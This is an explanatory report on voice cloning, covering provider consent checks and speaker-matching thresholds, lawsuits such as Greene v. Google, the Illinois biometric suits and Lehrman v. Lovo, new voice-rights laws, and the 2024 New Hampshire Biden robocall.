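Speechify, another voice company, avoids this problem in its programming interface by issuing a new phrase for each voice. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the customer can use it only once, so the speaker has to take part each time a voice is copied.

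### How software compares two speakers

Neither company's guide explains how the comparison works, but the usual method relies on speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that Jia and colleagues used to copy voices. A network turns the consent recording into one list, *a*, and the sample into another, *b*. The software then calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

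|*a*| is the length of the list in the geometric sense, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². A similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and the more the directions differ, the lower the number. The software accepts the pair if the similarity reaches a threshold that the provider has chosen.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An actor's consent recording has the embedding (3, 4, 0), although a real embedding would be far longer. The table shows what happens with four different samples:

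| Sample | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor, calm | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | accept | accept | accept |
| The actor, shouting in character | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | accept | reject | reject |
| The actor's sister | (1, 2, 2) | 0.73 | accept | accept | reject |
| A stranger | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | reject | reject | reject |

For the sister, the top of the fraction is 3×1 + 4×2 + 0×2 = 11. The lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 11/15, or 0.73.

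Accepting the sister is a false acceptance, and rejecting the actor is a false rejection. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In this example, the sister scores higher than the shouting actor, so no threshold classifies all four samples correctly, and the provider would need a better network.

The shouting actor is a realistic case. While training FlexiVoice, Chen and colleagues found that speaker embeddings also reflected pitch and emotion. OpenAI advises customers to record the sample with exactly the tone and energy they want in the copy, so a sample for a cartoon villain could sound very different from a consent statement read at a desk.

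Suppose a provider receives 10,000 honest requests, plus 200 in which the two recordings come from different people. These numbers are invented too:

| Threshold | Honest requests rejected | Mismatched requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1%, or 100 | 5%, or 10 |
| Strict | 6%, or 600 | 0.5%, or 1 |

The strict threshold prevents nine unauthorised voices and makes 500 more honest customers try again. That is probably worthwhile, because an honest customer can make a new recording in a few minutes, while a person whose voice somebody has copied may never find out.

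These consent checks can exclude people whose voices have changed. Someone with an illness that affects speech may want to copy their voice from an old recording, but a consent recording made today might not match it. A person who can no longer speak can't read the consent sentence aloud, and neither company's guide describes another way for them to consent.

Even a correct match is only evidence that the same person made both recordings. An employee who reads the consent sentence under pressure from a manager will still pass, as will someone who doesn't know what a synthetic voice model is.

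### Where Google does not offer cloning

Google blocks voice cloning in AI Studio in some places. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, these include the UK, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), India, Texas and Illinois. Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026), an article on a small French news site, adds Switzerland and notes that Google gives no reason. Google's developer guide describes cloning through the programming interface without mentioning any regional limit, so it is unclear whether the block also applies there.

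For the two American states, the likely reason is their biometric privacy laws, which restrict the collection of voiceprints (measurements that identify a person by voice). Google also withheld a photo-editing feature from users in Texas and Illinois in 2025. Android Authority (2025) suggested these laws as a possible reason, but a Google representative confirmed only that the feature was unavailable.

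If biometric law is the reason, the consent check may contribute to the legal risk. Google presumably calculates embeddings to compare two speakers, and a speaker embedding is at least close to what these laws call a voiceprint. A company that only asks customers to tick a box doesn't need an embedding to check consent. But dropping the check might not remove the legal risk, because many cloning systems calculate an embedding anyway to make the copy.

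European data protection law also gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people, and the UK and Switzerland have similar rules. India fits this explanation less well, since its 2023 data protection act has no special category for biometric data.

Actu Alt Plus notes that the EU's transparency rules for AI became applicable less than two months before Google's launch, but that nobody has stated a connection. The rules would be an odd reason to block only cloning, because they concern synthetic speech in general, and people in France can still use Google's ready-made voices and design new ones from a description.

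The block apparently depends on where the customer is. If so, it doesn't stop a customer in Canada from copying the voice of someone in Paris who has made a consent recording, so it limits Google's legal risk more than it protects European voices.

### What the speaker has agreed to

An actor might read OpenAI's consent sentence for a company that makes museum audio guides. The sentence names OpenAI but not the company, and it doesn't state a purpose, end date or fee. Once the two recordings match, everything else depends on the contract between the actor and the company, if they have one.

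The most obvious gap is that the consent check doesn't cover what the voice may say. An actor recording in a studio would see the script, but a company with a copy of the actor's voice could use it next year to sell insurance or praise a mayor. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit impersonation, but a customer can follow all of them and still make the voice say something the actor would have refused to read.

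Tone is easier to overlook. OpenAI tells customers that the model copies a sample's tone, cadence and pauses, so an actor who recorded a calm sample might expect the copy to stay calm. But a model like FlexiVoice can change the copy's tone. A contract could list permitted emotions as well as permitted subjects, and the actor could use the company's saved style instructions to help check that the company followed it.

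Google is also preparing a remixing feature, which according to Constantin will adjust a voice's timbre, pitch, pace and accent. If customers can apply it to a copied voice, they could make the actor's voice deeper and change its accent. At some point listeners would no longer recognise the actor. That might make the use more acceptable, because nobody would connect the actor with it, or less acceptable, because the company would get a new narrator out of the actor's work, perhaps without paying.

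Neither procedure limits how long the permission lasts. Google has a one-year limit on storing unused voices, but it doesn't involve the actor and restarts with every use, so a voice used in a weekly series could be kept indefinitely.

Withdrawing consent is harder still. OpenAI's guide lists requests for a "deleted or revoked voice" as an error, so OpenAI can evidently disable a voice, but the guide doesn't describe how a speaker would ask for this. The customer holds the account, and the speaker may not have one. Deleting the voice would also leave the finished audio guides in the museums. That may be fair if the actor agreed to them, but less so if the actor is withdrawing because the company misled them.

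Actors' unions have negotiated some protections that these checks lack. In 2024 the American union SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for synthetic voices in advertising. The agreement lets actors set a price for their voices and requires their consent for each advertisement. The union's 2025 agreement with video game companies lets performers suspend their consent to new synthetic material during a strike. Requiring permission for each use is therefore workable, at least where there is a union and a budget. Someone who lends their voice to a friend's podcast will probably be protected only by the recorded consent statement.

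### Who can consent for the dead

The voice of Barbara Cartland, the British romantic novelist who died in 2000, has been cloned. She died long before a few seconds of recording were enough to copy a voice, and she cannot read out a consent sentence, so the clone has to depend on somebody else's permission. Google's and OpenAI's published procedures don't provide for such a case, because even an heir with full legal rights would fail the speaker match.

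One candidate for giving consent is whoever owns the recordings. A broadcaster may be free to sell an old interview from its archive, but Cartland gave the interview to be heard answering those questions, not to supply material for new sentences. Owning the tape seems a poor basis for allowing someone to create new speech from it.

The heirs have a better claim, but its legal strength varies by country. In California, if a person's voice had commercial value, their heirs can control its commercial use for 70 years after the person's death. English law gives even living people no general right of this kind, and British data protection law doesn't cover the dead. A British novelist's family may therefore have to rely largely on any copyrights and contracts they hold.

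Families can also disagree about consent. *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, used a synthetic copy of his voice to speak a few lines he had written but never recorded. The director said he had checked with people close to Bourdain, but Ottavia Busia, from whom Bourdain had separated before his death, publicly denied approving it.

The use the heirs permit matters at least as much as who they are. Cartland dictated novels to a secretary, so a clone that reads one aloud is speaking words she once spoke and chose to publish, and the heirs don't have to guess much about what she would have wanted. They have to guess more if the clone advertises perfume or reads a new romance written by a language model, and they may earn money by deciding that she would have agreed. Their permission is still better than none, but it shouldn't count for as much as the speaker's own.

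People can leave written instructions for how their voice may be used after they die, so that their families don't have to guess. An instruction such as "My own books, but no advertisements" would remove most of the guesswork.

### Voices made from a description

Voice design doesn't use a recording, so there is no speaker to ask for consent. OpenAI requires no consent recording for it, and any customer with API access can create up to 100 voices. OpenAI relies instead on its rules against imitating named people and characters and against creating children's voices.

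A rule about names addresses deliberate imitation but does little about accidental resemblance. A customer with nobody in mind might ask for a hoarse man in his sixties with a Welsh accent and a slow delivery, and get a voice that a real person would take for his own. OpenAI warns customers that their voices may not be unique, but this refers to other customers getting similar ones. American courts are now considering whether a real person can object to a resemblance.

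A provider could in principle check whether each new voice resembles a real person's, but it would need that person's voiceprint for the comparison. Protecting everyone this way would require a database of everyone's voiceprints, which biometric privacy laws are meant to discourage.

Comparing a new voice with a long list of other people's voices could also produce many false matches. Suppose the software confuses two unrelated voices once in 1,000 comparisons (an invented rate). Comparing a new voice with a million people would then produce about 1,000 matches. Even with a list of only 200 celebrities, nearly one new voice in five would match somebody. These matches might not all be mistakes, because unrelated people sometimes sound alike.

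Keverenge and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch*, report that Google is working on a "Create a voice" feature that would let Gemini app users design their own voices. Users would describe an accent, a tone and a speed, or choose "Surprise me" without writing a description. Someone who chooses "Surprise me" can't be trying to imitate anyone, but the voice could still resemble a real person's, and a rule about prompts wouldn't catch this because there would be no prompt to check.

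### The rest of the market

Google and OpenAI are stricter than much of the industry was in early 2025. In March of that year Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, let its researchers copy a voice from publicly available audio with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. The researchers only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to copy it. The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps that made unauthorised copying harder.

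Honest customers learn the rule from a consent tick box, and the company can use it as grounds to close an account later. It doesn't protect the speaker when the voice is copied, because only the person who wants the voice ticks it.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for instance by having the speaker read a unique script. Speechify now does this in its programming interface with single-use phrases. This check replaces a tick box for developers and is in one respect stricter than OpenAI's, though Speechify's app for ordinary users may work differently. xAI's request form, however, requires only a reference recording.

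Freely downloadable models, such as VoiceSculptor, have no consent check, because the check is part of the service that a company runs around its model.

Fraudsters therefore have alternatives, so the checks at Google and OpenAI probably do little to reduce total fraud. They are more useful against carelessness. A marketing manager who has a narrator's old recordings and needs one more line is unlikely to install a speech model just to avoid contacting the narrator. If the provider requires a consent recording, the manager has to ask, and the narrator can set a fee or refuse.

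## Greene v. Google and the Illinois suits: who controls a voice

A consent check applies when a customer asks a provider to copy a particular person's voice, so it doesn't protect someone who hears his own voice in a company's ready-made narrator. David Greene, a former host of the American public radio programme *Morning Edition*, says this happened to him with NotebookLM, a Google product that can turn a user's documents into a podcast.

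### The voice Greene heard

In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM called Audio Overviews, which generates a chatty discussion of a user's documents between a male and a female host. That autumn a former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026), Greene had never heard of the product. When he listened, he recognised his cadence and intonation, and even the "uhhs" and "likes" that he had tried for years to drop.

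Greene sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California state court on 23 January 2026. *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) alleges that Google trained its model on recordings of him. It also alleges that, "regardless of the precise technical means used", Google deliberately made the male host, whom he calls Charlie, sound so much like him that ordinary listeners took the voice for his. He could win on the second allegation even if he failed to prove the first.

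Google calls the allegations baseless and says the male host's voice is based on that of a professional actor it hired. This defense answers the training allegation better than the imitation allegation, because a company can hire an actor to imitate someone.

Greene says the resemblance costs him money. Speechify signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow and Snoop Dogg before it made AI versions of their voices, so there is a market for well-known voices. He argues that buyers will avoid his if people associate it with Google. He also dislikes what users can make the voice say, having read that people could use the tool to spread conspiracy theories. He wants damages and the deletion of any data that Google obtained from him.

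### What the forensic comparison can establish

Greene consulted a company that makes voice recognition software. The company compared Charlie with recordings from *Morning Edition* and from *Left, Right & Center*, the political podcast he now hosts, and reported that it was 53% to 60% confident that Google had used his voice in training.

These percentages are scores, not probabilities, on a company scale that runs from −100% to 100%. The company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also compared Charlie with other hosts from NPR, the public radio network, and found little or no similarity, which makes it less likely that the software was merely responding to a public radio speaking style.

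It does not rule out coincidence. Suppose the software gives a score this high to one unrelated pair of speakers in 1,000, and that 500 American broadcasters have voices their colleagues would recognise. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that Charlie matches at least one of them by accident is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Greene had his voice tested because people had already noticed a resemblance, and any of the other 499 would have done the same in his place. Some NotebookLM users have in fact named other people, including the technology podcaster Leo Laporte.

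Comparing Greene's score with the actor's would be most informative. If the same software scored the actor at 95%, Greene's 53% to 60% would look like an ordinary resemblance between two men.

The chief executive of the software company concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice, but the score does not prove this. The software measures how alike two recordings sound, and an actor who happens to sound like Greene would produce the same result. Greene's argument that the product could not have produced his voice without being trained on it has the same weakness. In 2018, Jia and colleagues were already generating usable voices that belonged to nobody in their training data.

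Greene's lawyers encourage people to listen for themselves, but their examples favour him. They uploaded two excerpts from his podcast to NotebookLM and set its summaries beside the originals, so listeners hear Charlie discuss the same subjects just after Greene does. A fairer test would have Charlie talk about something unrelated, mix that clip with clips of several other men, and ask people who know Greene's voice to pick out the one that sounds like him.

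The unprompted reactions are better evidence. Mike Pesca, a podcaster who used to work with Greene, recognised Greene's voice the first time he heard NotebookLM and assumed Google had paid him. In October 2024, more than a year before the lawsuit, a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote that one of the voices sounded "eerily like" Greene.

### A car advertisement and a corn chip

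Greene relies mainly on California's right of publicity, which is found in both a statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, and common law, which judges have developed case by case. The common-law protection for voices comes largely from two disputes over advertisements.

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing in a commercial for Ford. When her manager refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had a licence to use the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

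In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue over a commercial that imitated her singing. Under California law, a company wrongs a professional singer if it deliberately imitates her distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the advertising agency that made the commercial.

The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to appear in advertisements. In 1988 an agency working for Frito-Lay hired a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate his rasp well to sing in a Doritos commercial. A lawyer had warned the agency of the risk, but it went ahead. A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, most of it in punitive damages, and in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the appeals court upheld nearly all of the award.

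The Waits case also helped to separate a voice from a style. The trial judge told the jury that reminding people of Waits was not enough, and that people who knew his voice had to believe he was singing in the commercial. Greene has some evidence of such confusion, since Pesca thought he was hearing Greene. The Poynter reviewer, however, knew the voice was synthetic and was only reminded of Greene.

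Labelling the podcast as AI-generated might not help Google on this point, because a listener who knows that Charlie is synthetic can still believe, as Pesca did, that Greene sold his voice.

Greene also has to show that his voice is widely known. About 13 million people listened to *Morning Edition* in his years as a host, but many of them may recognize his voice without knowing whose it is. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the Washington Post that Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume Google's voice is his to affect his reputation or income. Grimmelmann said Greene would not need to prove that Google trained on his recordings.

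The question of training matters more under the statute, section 3344, which covers a person's own voice. Midler could not use it because the voice in the commercial belonged to the other singer. If Charlie's voice comes from an actor, Greene may have the same problem. If Google built it from Greene's recordings, he can argue that the product uses his actual voice. The statute also requires the use to be knowing, which helps explain why Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026) predicts that "knowing use" and the training data will be central.

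### Out of state court and back again

Google moved the case to federal court on 2 March (Google, 2026). Its lawyers argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, so federal copyright law displaced his state-law claims.

Copyright law would have suited Google better, because it lets anyone imitate the sounds on a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself, and because a broadcaster often owns the copyright in a host's programmes.

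Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to the state court on 23 July. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) distinguishes what goes into Google's model from what comes out. He wrote that Greene's claims concern the output, a voice that sounds like Greene's. Nobody can hold copyright in a voice. A recording can capture one performance but not the whole of a voice, because the owner can always say something new.

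For contrast, Breyer cited an earlier case in which copyright law governed a singer's complaint because she objected to the use of a sample from her recording. Google argued that Midler's case was different because a person did the imitating. Breyer disagreed because the appeals court's reasoning covered voice imitation in general. He wrote that Greene's claims are like Midler's, "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

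That sentence helps Greene, but Breyer wrote it while deciding which court should hear the case. He did not decide whether Charlie sounds like Greene, whether Google trained on Greene's recordings or whether Greene's voice is famous enough. He also did not rule on Google's request to dismiss the case.

The decision also limits Greene's case. Breyer noted that copyright law would displace the unfair competition claim to the extent that it rested on copying alone. Greene can still use evidence about training to show how Google got the voice, but he can't easily sue over the training itself.

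Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, which argues that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October that a judge had overruled it. The ruling means that Google has to respond to Greene's allegations and that Greene can go on to demand documents. It isn't evidence that the factual allegations are true, because the judge has to assume they are when deciding a demurrer.

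Google's documents could settle much of the dispute. If Google hired an actor, it presumably has a contract, studio recordings and some record of what it asked for. A request for "someone like David Greene" would suggest imitation more strongly than a request for "a warm public radio host".

### When nobody set out to copy anyone

The singers in the Midler and Waits cases knew whom they were imitating. A speech model can come to sound like someone in other ways, and the old legal rules don't suit some of them well.

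If Google's actor simply sounds like Greene, Greene should lose his common-law claim, because Midler's case required deliberate imitation. This seems right, since otherwise an actor who happened to sound like someone more famous would need that person's permission to work.

The likeness could also have arisen by accident and then been noticed by somebody at Google. Greene alleges that Google chose his voice as the default from the available options because podcast listeners would find it familiar. A company that generates a hundred voices and picks one because it sounds like a well-loved broadcaster hasn't imitated anyone in the usual sense, but it is trading on his reputation just as Ford's agency traded on Midler's. Neither case dealt with this kind of selection. Treating a knowing choice as deliberate imitation would be a fairly small step, and without it a company could avoid liability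 by generating voices until one was close enough.

A model trained on thousands of broadcasters may produce a voice with some of the habits they share. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Post that Greene may lose if a jury hears an archetypal presenter's delivery that the model learned from a large dataset. Part of Greene's manner is common among radio presenters. He sounds conversational because Don Gonyea, an older NPR correspondent, taught him to imagine talking to one friend, and many others do something similar.

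Voice design and style instructions can let a user imitate a person without naming him. A user could ask for "a warm American baritone, unhurried, who hesitates before the main point and says 'like' a little too often". That might describe Greene, but it also describes many other men. If the user had Greene in mind, the imitation is deliberate, but the provider receives only the description and cannot know whom the user meant.

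Narration prompted to reproduce Greene's manner in an obviously different timbre would probably count as imitating style, which the Waits jury had to disregard. But the boundary isn't firm. In 1992 the same appeals court let Vanna White, a game show presenter, sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on her show. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, but the combination made it clear who was meant. A synthetic political podcast with Greene's hesitations, his show's format and his usual greeting to guests might identify him in the same way, whatever its timbre.

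Text-to-speech pipelines make the intent to imitate a voice easier to prove. Midler needed a witness to testify about what the agency had told the singer who imitated her. But if a producer types "make him sound like the guy from *Morning Edition*" into a style field, the instruction may stay in a settings file for years.

### The Illinois suits against training

Seven journalists and audiobook narrators in Illinois took almost the opposite approach from Greene. In *Complaint*, filed on 11 May, Marin, Rogers and colleagues (2026) object to Google's use of their recordings to train its models. Their main claim does not require them to show that any Google product sounds like them or that they are famous.

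Several of them are well known anyway. Carol Marin spent five decades in broadcast news, Yohance Lacour's podcast *You Didn't See Nothin* won a Pulitzer Prize, and Lindsey Dorcus has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They and the others say Google's products now compete with them at a fraction of the price, and they hope to represent everyone in the same position.

The suit relies on the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. The act covers fingerprints, scans of the eye, hand or face, and voiceprints. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The rules are strict because people can replace a stolen card number but not their voice.

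A person can sue without proving any loss. The act provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if these are higher. For a class of 10,000 speakers, that would come to $10 million or $50 million.

The totals could once have been much larger. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law each time it collects the data. Under that ruling, a company that recklessly took a voiceprint from each of 200 audiobooks could have owed their narrator $1 million. In 2024 the state legislature limited a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

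Marin and colleagues also want Google to destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed recordings. They argue that the models' parameters now contain their voiceprints, so Google cannot simply delete the voiceprints from a database. Google may find this demand more alarming than the damages.

The plaintiffs also point to Google's consent check for cloned voices. They argue it shows that Google knew how to ask for consent but chose not to seek it from the people whose speech trained the underlying models.

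### Whether training takes a voiceprint

The claims under the act depend on whether Google collected voiceprints, a term the act does not define. Courts have generally held that an ordinary recording is not a voiceprint. A voiceprint must be a measurement, taken from the recording, that can identify the speaker.

Marin and colleagues point to Google's published research, which describes a system that converts speech into acoustic tokens. Its developers say the tokens capture details that include "speaker characteristics". Another model then learns to predict the tokens. The plaintiffs infer that Google trained its commercial products the same way, and that those products therefore contain the speakers' identifying features.

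The argument that acoustic tokens are voiceprints because they retain the voice is weaker than it sounds, since it would seem to make an MP3 file a voiceprint too. Both are compressed forms of audio that preserve the speaker's characteristics. Someone could identify Marin by decoding the tokens and running the result through speaker verification software, but they could also identify him from the original broadcast.

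Speaker embeddings are a much better candidate, because software can use them to tell people apart. Developers who train on podcasts commonly use software to work out who is speaking when, and that software usually calculates embeddings. If Google did this with Marin's broadcasts, it measured her voice in much the way the law describes, even if it later deleted the embeddings. How Google sorted its training data may therefore matter more in court than the finished model.

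In June, Google (2026) moved to dismiss another of the Illinois suits. Its lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had not properly alleged that Google isolated or extracted voiceprints, or that the data could identify them. The second argument has support in a 2024 decision by a federal appeals court in California, which rejected a BIPA claim against Meta because the measurements Meta took from the faces of people without accounts could not identify them. That decision does not bind the federal courts in Illinois. Companies in BIPA cases also often argue that the relevant conduct took place outside Illinois, an argument that may appeal to a company that trains its models in data centres elsewhere.

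Other developers face similar suits. Journalists and podcasters sued Nvidia on 12 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). Independent musicians had already sued Google and the companies behind the music generators Suno and Udio. In late July, Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss the narrators' cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Those requests were pending in early August.

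People who defend training point out that human narrators also learn by listening to other narrators, without asking permission. The comparison has some force against the idea that all training is theft. It is less useful against BIPA, because that law regulates the taking of measurements, and a student who learns the craft by listening to Dorcus does not create a file that can identify her.

The same feature limits what the narrators can gain. BIPA is a privacy law, but the narrators worry mostly about losing work. If they win, a developer could pay the damages, leave out speakers from Illinois and train an equally good model on people from Ohio. Dorcus would be compensated, but publishers would still have a cheap alternative to hiring her.

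### The actors Lovo recorded

The facts in *Lehrman v. Lovo* are clearer. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. By their account, the anonymous customer told Lehrman the recordings were for academic research and told Sage they were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. The customer worked for Lovo, a voice company, which later sold synthetic versions of both actors' voices under invented names. Lehrman later heard his own voice in a YouTube video about the war in Ukraine and on a podcast about the dangers of AI.

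In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the actors' trademark and copyright claims but let their publicity claim continue (de Leon, 2025). Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from, but the actors' voices were the product itself. Copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from imitating the voice on it.

The actors did better under New York's privacy statute, which bars companies from using a person's voice for trade without written consent. The judge accepted that this ban could cover a synthetic copy. Claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices also went ahead. As with Greene, the judge was deciding whether the actors had a case, and Lovo could still dispute the facts.

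The New York statute protects any living person, so Lehrman and Sage did not have to prove that the public knew their voices. In California, a working narrator would struggle to meet the test from Midler's case, since hardly anyone can name the narrator of an insurance advertisement. This difference between the states matters more to most voice actors than anything in Greene's case.

Lehrman and Sage also know who recorded them and what the customer promised, because the messages were still on Fiverr. An actor who signs a broad contract is in a weaker position, because a company can argue that the contract allows a synthetic voice. Many voice actors have agreed to such terms, often before anyone had thought of cloning.

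### New rights over voices

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), the first American law written for this problem, took effect on 1 July 2024. It protects any voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, whether real or simulated, which removes the difficulty Midler had with California's statute. It also applies to suppliers of software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A general speech model has other purposes, so the act would probably cover a website that sells celebrity voice clones but not Gemini.

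The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. Senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, but as of December 2026 it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers highly realistic, computer-generated copies that people can readily identify as a particular individual. Online platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after receiving a notice. A living adult could license a digital copy for at most ten years at a time, in a written contract with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. This would give more protection to the actor who reads a consent sentence for a museum guide, because that sentence has no end date or stated purpose.

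As of December 2026, Britain has no general personality right, although the government asked whether it should have one in a consultation that opened in December 2024. A celebrity can sue for "passing off" if a company misleads the public into thinking that the celebrity has endorsed a product. Performers also have rights in recordings of their performances, but these do not cover imitations. The Save Our Voices campaign wants stronger protection against the unauthorised copying of voices.

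| | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES Act | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force in Tennessee | Proposed | No general right; campaign for change |
| Covers a synthetic imitation | Yes | Yes, if highly realistic | Only if it misleads the public |
| Requires fame | No | No | In practice, yes |
| After death | Ten years, and longer if the use continues | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | No general right |

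Neither American measure would help the Illinois plaintiffs much, because both concern copies of identifiable people, not the use of recordings in training. The measures would not decide Greene's case either, because he would still have to show that listeners identify Charlie as him, and Google could still argue that the voice is someone else's.

A broader right calls for caution. If resemblance alone were enough for a claim, well-known people could threaten impressionists, documentary makers and actors with similar voices, and many of them would give in to avoid legal costs. The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act both make exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody, but someone with a small podcast may not be able to afford a lawyer to argue that one applies.

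Greene isn't campaigning for new legislation, and Eisgrau thinks existing state laws can deal with cases like his. They may both be right about a famous broadcaster in California, but little-known narrators have the most to gain from a new law. Thousands of hours of their speech are available online, and in many places the law protects only celebrities' voices.

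## The New Hampshire robocall and later impersonation calls

Impersonation calls mostly harm the people who answer them, whereas the lawsuits over Greene's and the narrators' voices are about what speakers lose when a company copies them. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to stay at home.

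### A recording for $150

The voice said "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite expression of Biden's, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". The advice made no sense, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, found that the call was ordered by Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked on campaigns for decades (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). It reconstructed the call from emails, text messages, payment records and an interview with Kramer.

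Kramer wrote the script and emailed it on Saturday morning to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI software. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) names the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist. Carpenter made the recording with software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

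Kramer also hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that phones lists of people and plays them a message. It placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening and finished at 7:12 p.m., about an hour after the scheduled start. The recording cost less than two cents per call, not counting Voice Broadcasting's fee.

Estimates of the call's reach vary. Kramer asked for roughly 25,000 calls but later told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 people. Barrington and colleagues mention tens of thousands of recipients. The FCC's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the companies that placed the calls, but it doesn't show how many people listened, since some calls reached answering machines and some people presumably hung up.

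Listeners had reasons besides the cloned voice to believe the message. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. A familiar local name and a well-known catchphrase could reassure a listener who thought the voice sounded slightly odd.

There is no good evidence of how many people stayed at home because of the call. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, and the three voters who later sued Kramer all realised the call was fake and voted anyway.

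### How investigators traced it

Within minutes, at about 6:17 p.m., a man called Sullivan about a political call he had just received from her number. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from numbers she didn't know, and one woman told her that President Biden had called. Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

Phone companies keep records of who passed each call to them, and these can be used to trace a call even if it displays a false number. Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace such a call. An industry group that traces illegal calls followed some of the robocalls back to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle them. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation, which shares owners with Voice Broadcasting, and Life's records led to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the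 state announced that it had found their source.

Pindrop, a voice security company, separately analysed the audio and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' software. This helped to identify the tool, but investigators used the phone records and emails to identify the person.

Carpenter told NBC News on 23 February that he had made the recording and that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. He has since said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, and at his trial he described the robocall as "my one good deed this year". That explanation is hard to reconcile with his request to delete the emails or his weeks of silence. He also could have demonstrated the dangers without calling thousands of real voters two days before an election.

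### Fines, a settlement and an acquittal

| Party | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script and ordered the calls | $6 million FCC fine; acquitted of 22 criminal charges; ordered to pay three voters $22,500 in total |
| Paul Carpenter | Made the recording | Not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | Settled with the voters and agreed to take steps against misleading robocalls |
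| Lingo Telecom | Carried calls as the first provider | $1 million penalty and stricter checks on customers |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the speech software | Reportedly suspended the user's account; not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit |

The FCC calculated Kramer's fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) notes that the proposed fines for Kramer and Lingo were for false caller ID, not for the AI voice. Kramer could have faced the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

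American carriers attach a digital signature to a call to show how sure they are that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. According to the FCC, Lingo gave these calls the highest rating without checking whether the caller was entitled to use the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty and later settled for $1 million.

ElevenLabs faced almost no consequences over the New Hampshire robocall. More than a year later, as described above, its consent check for voice cloning was still a tick box.

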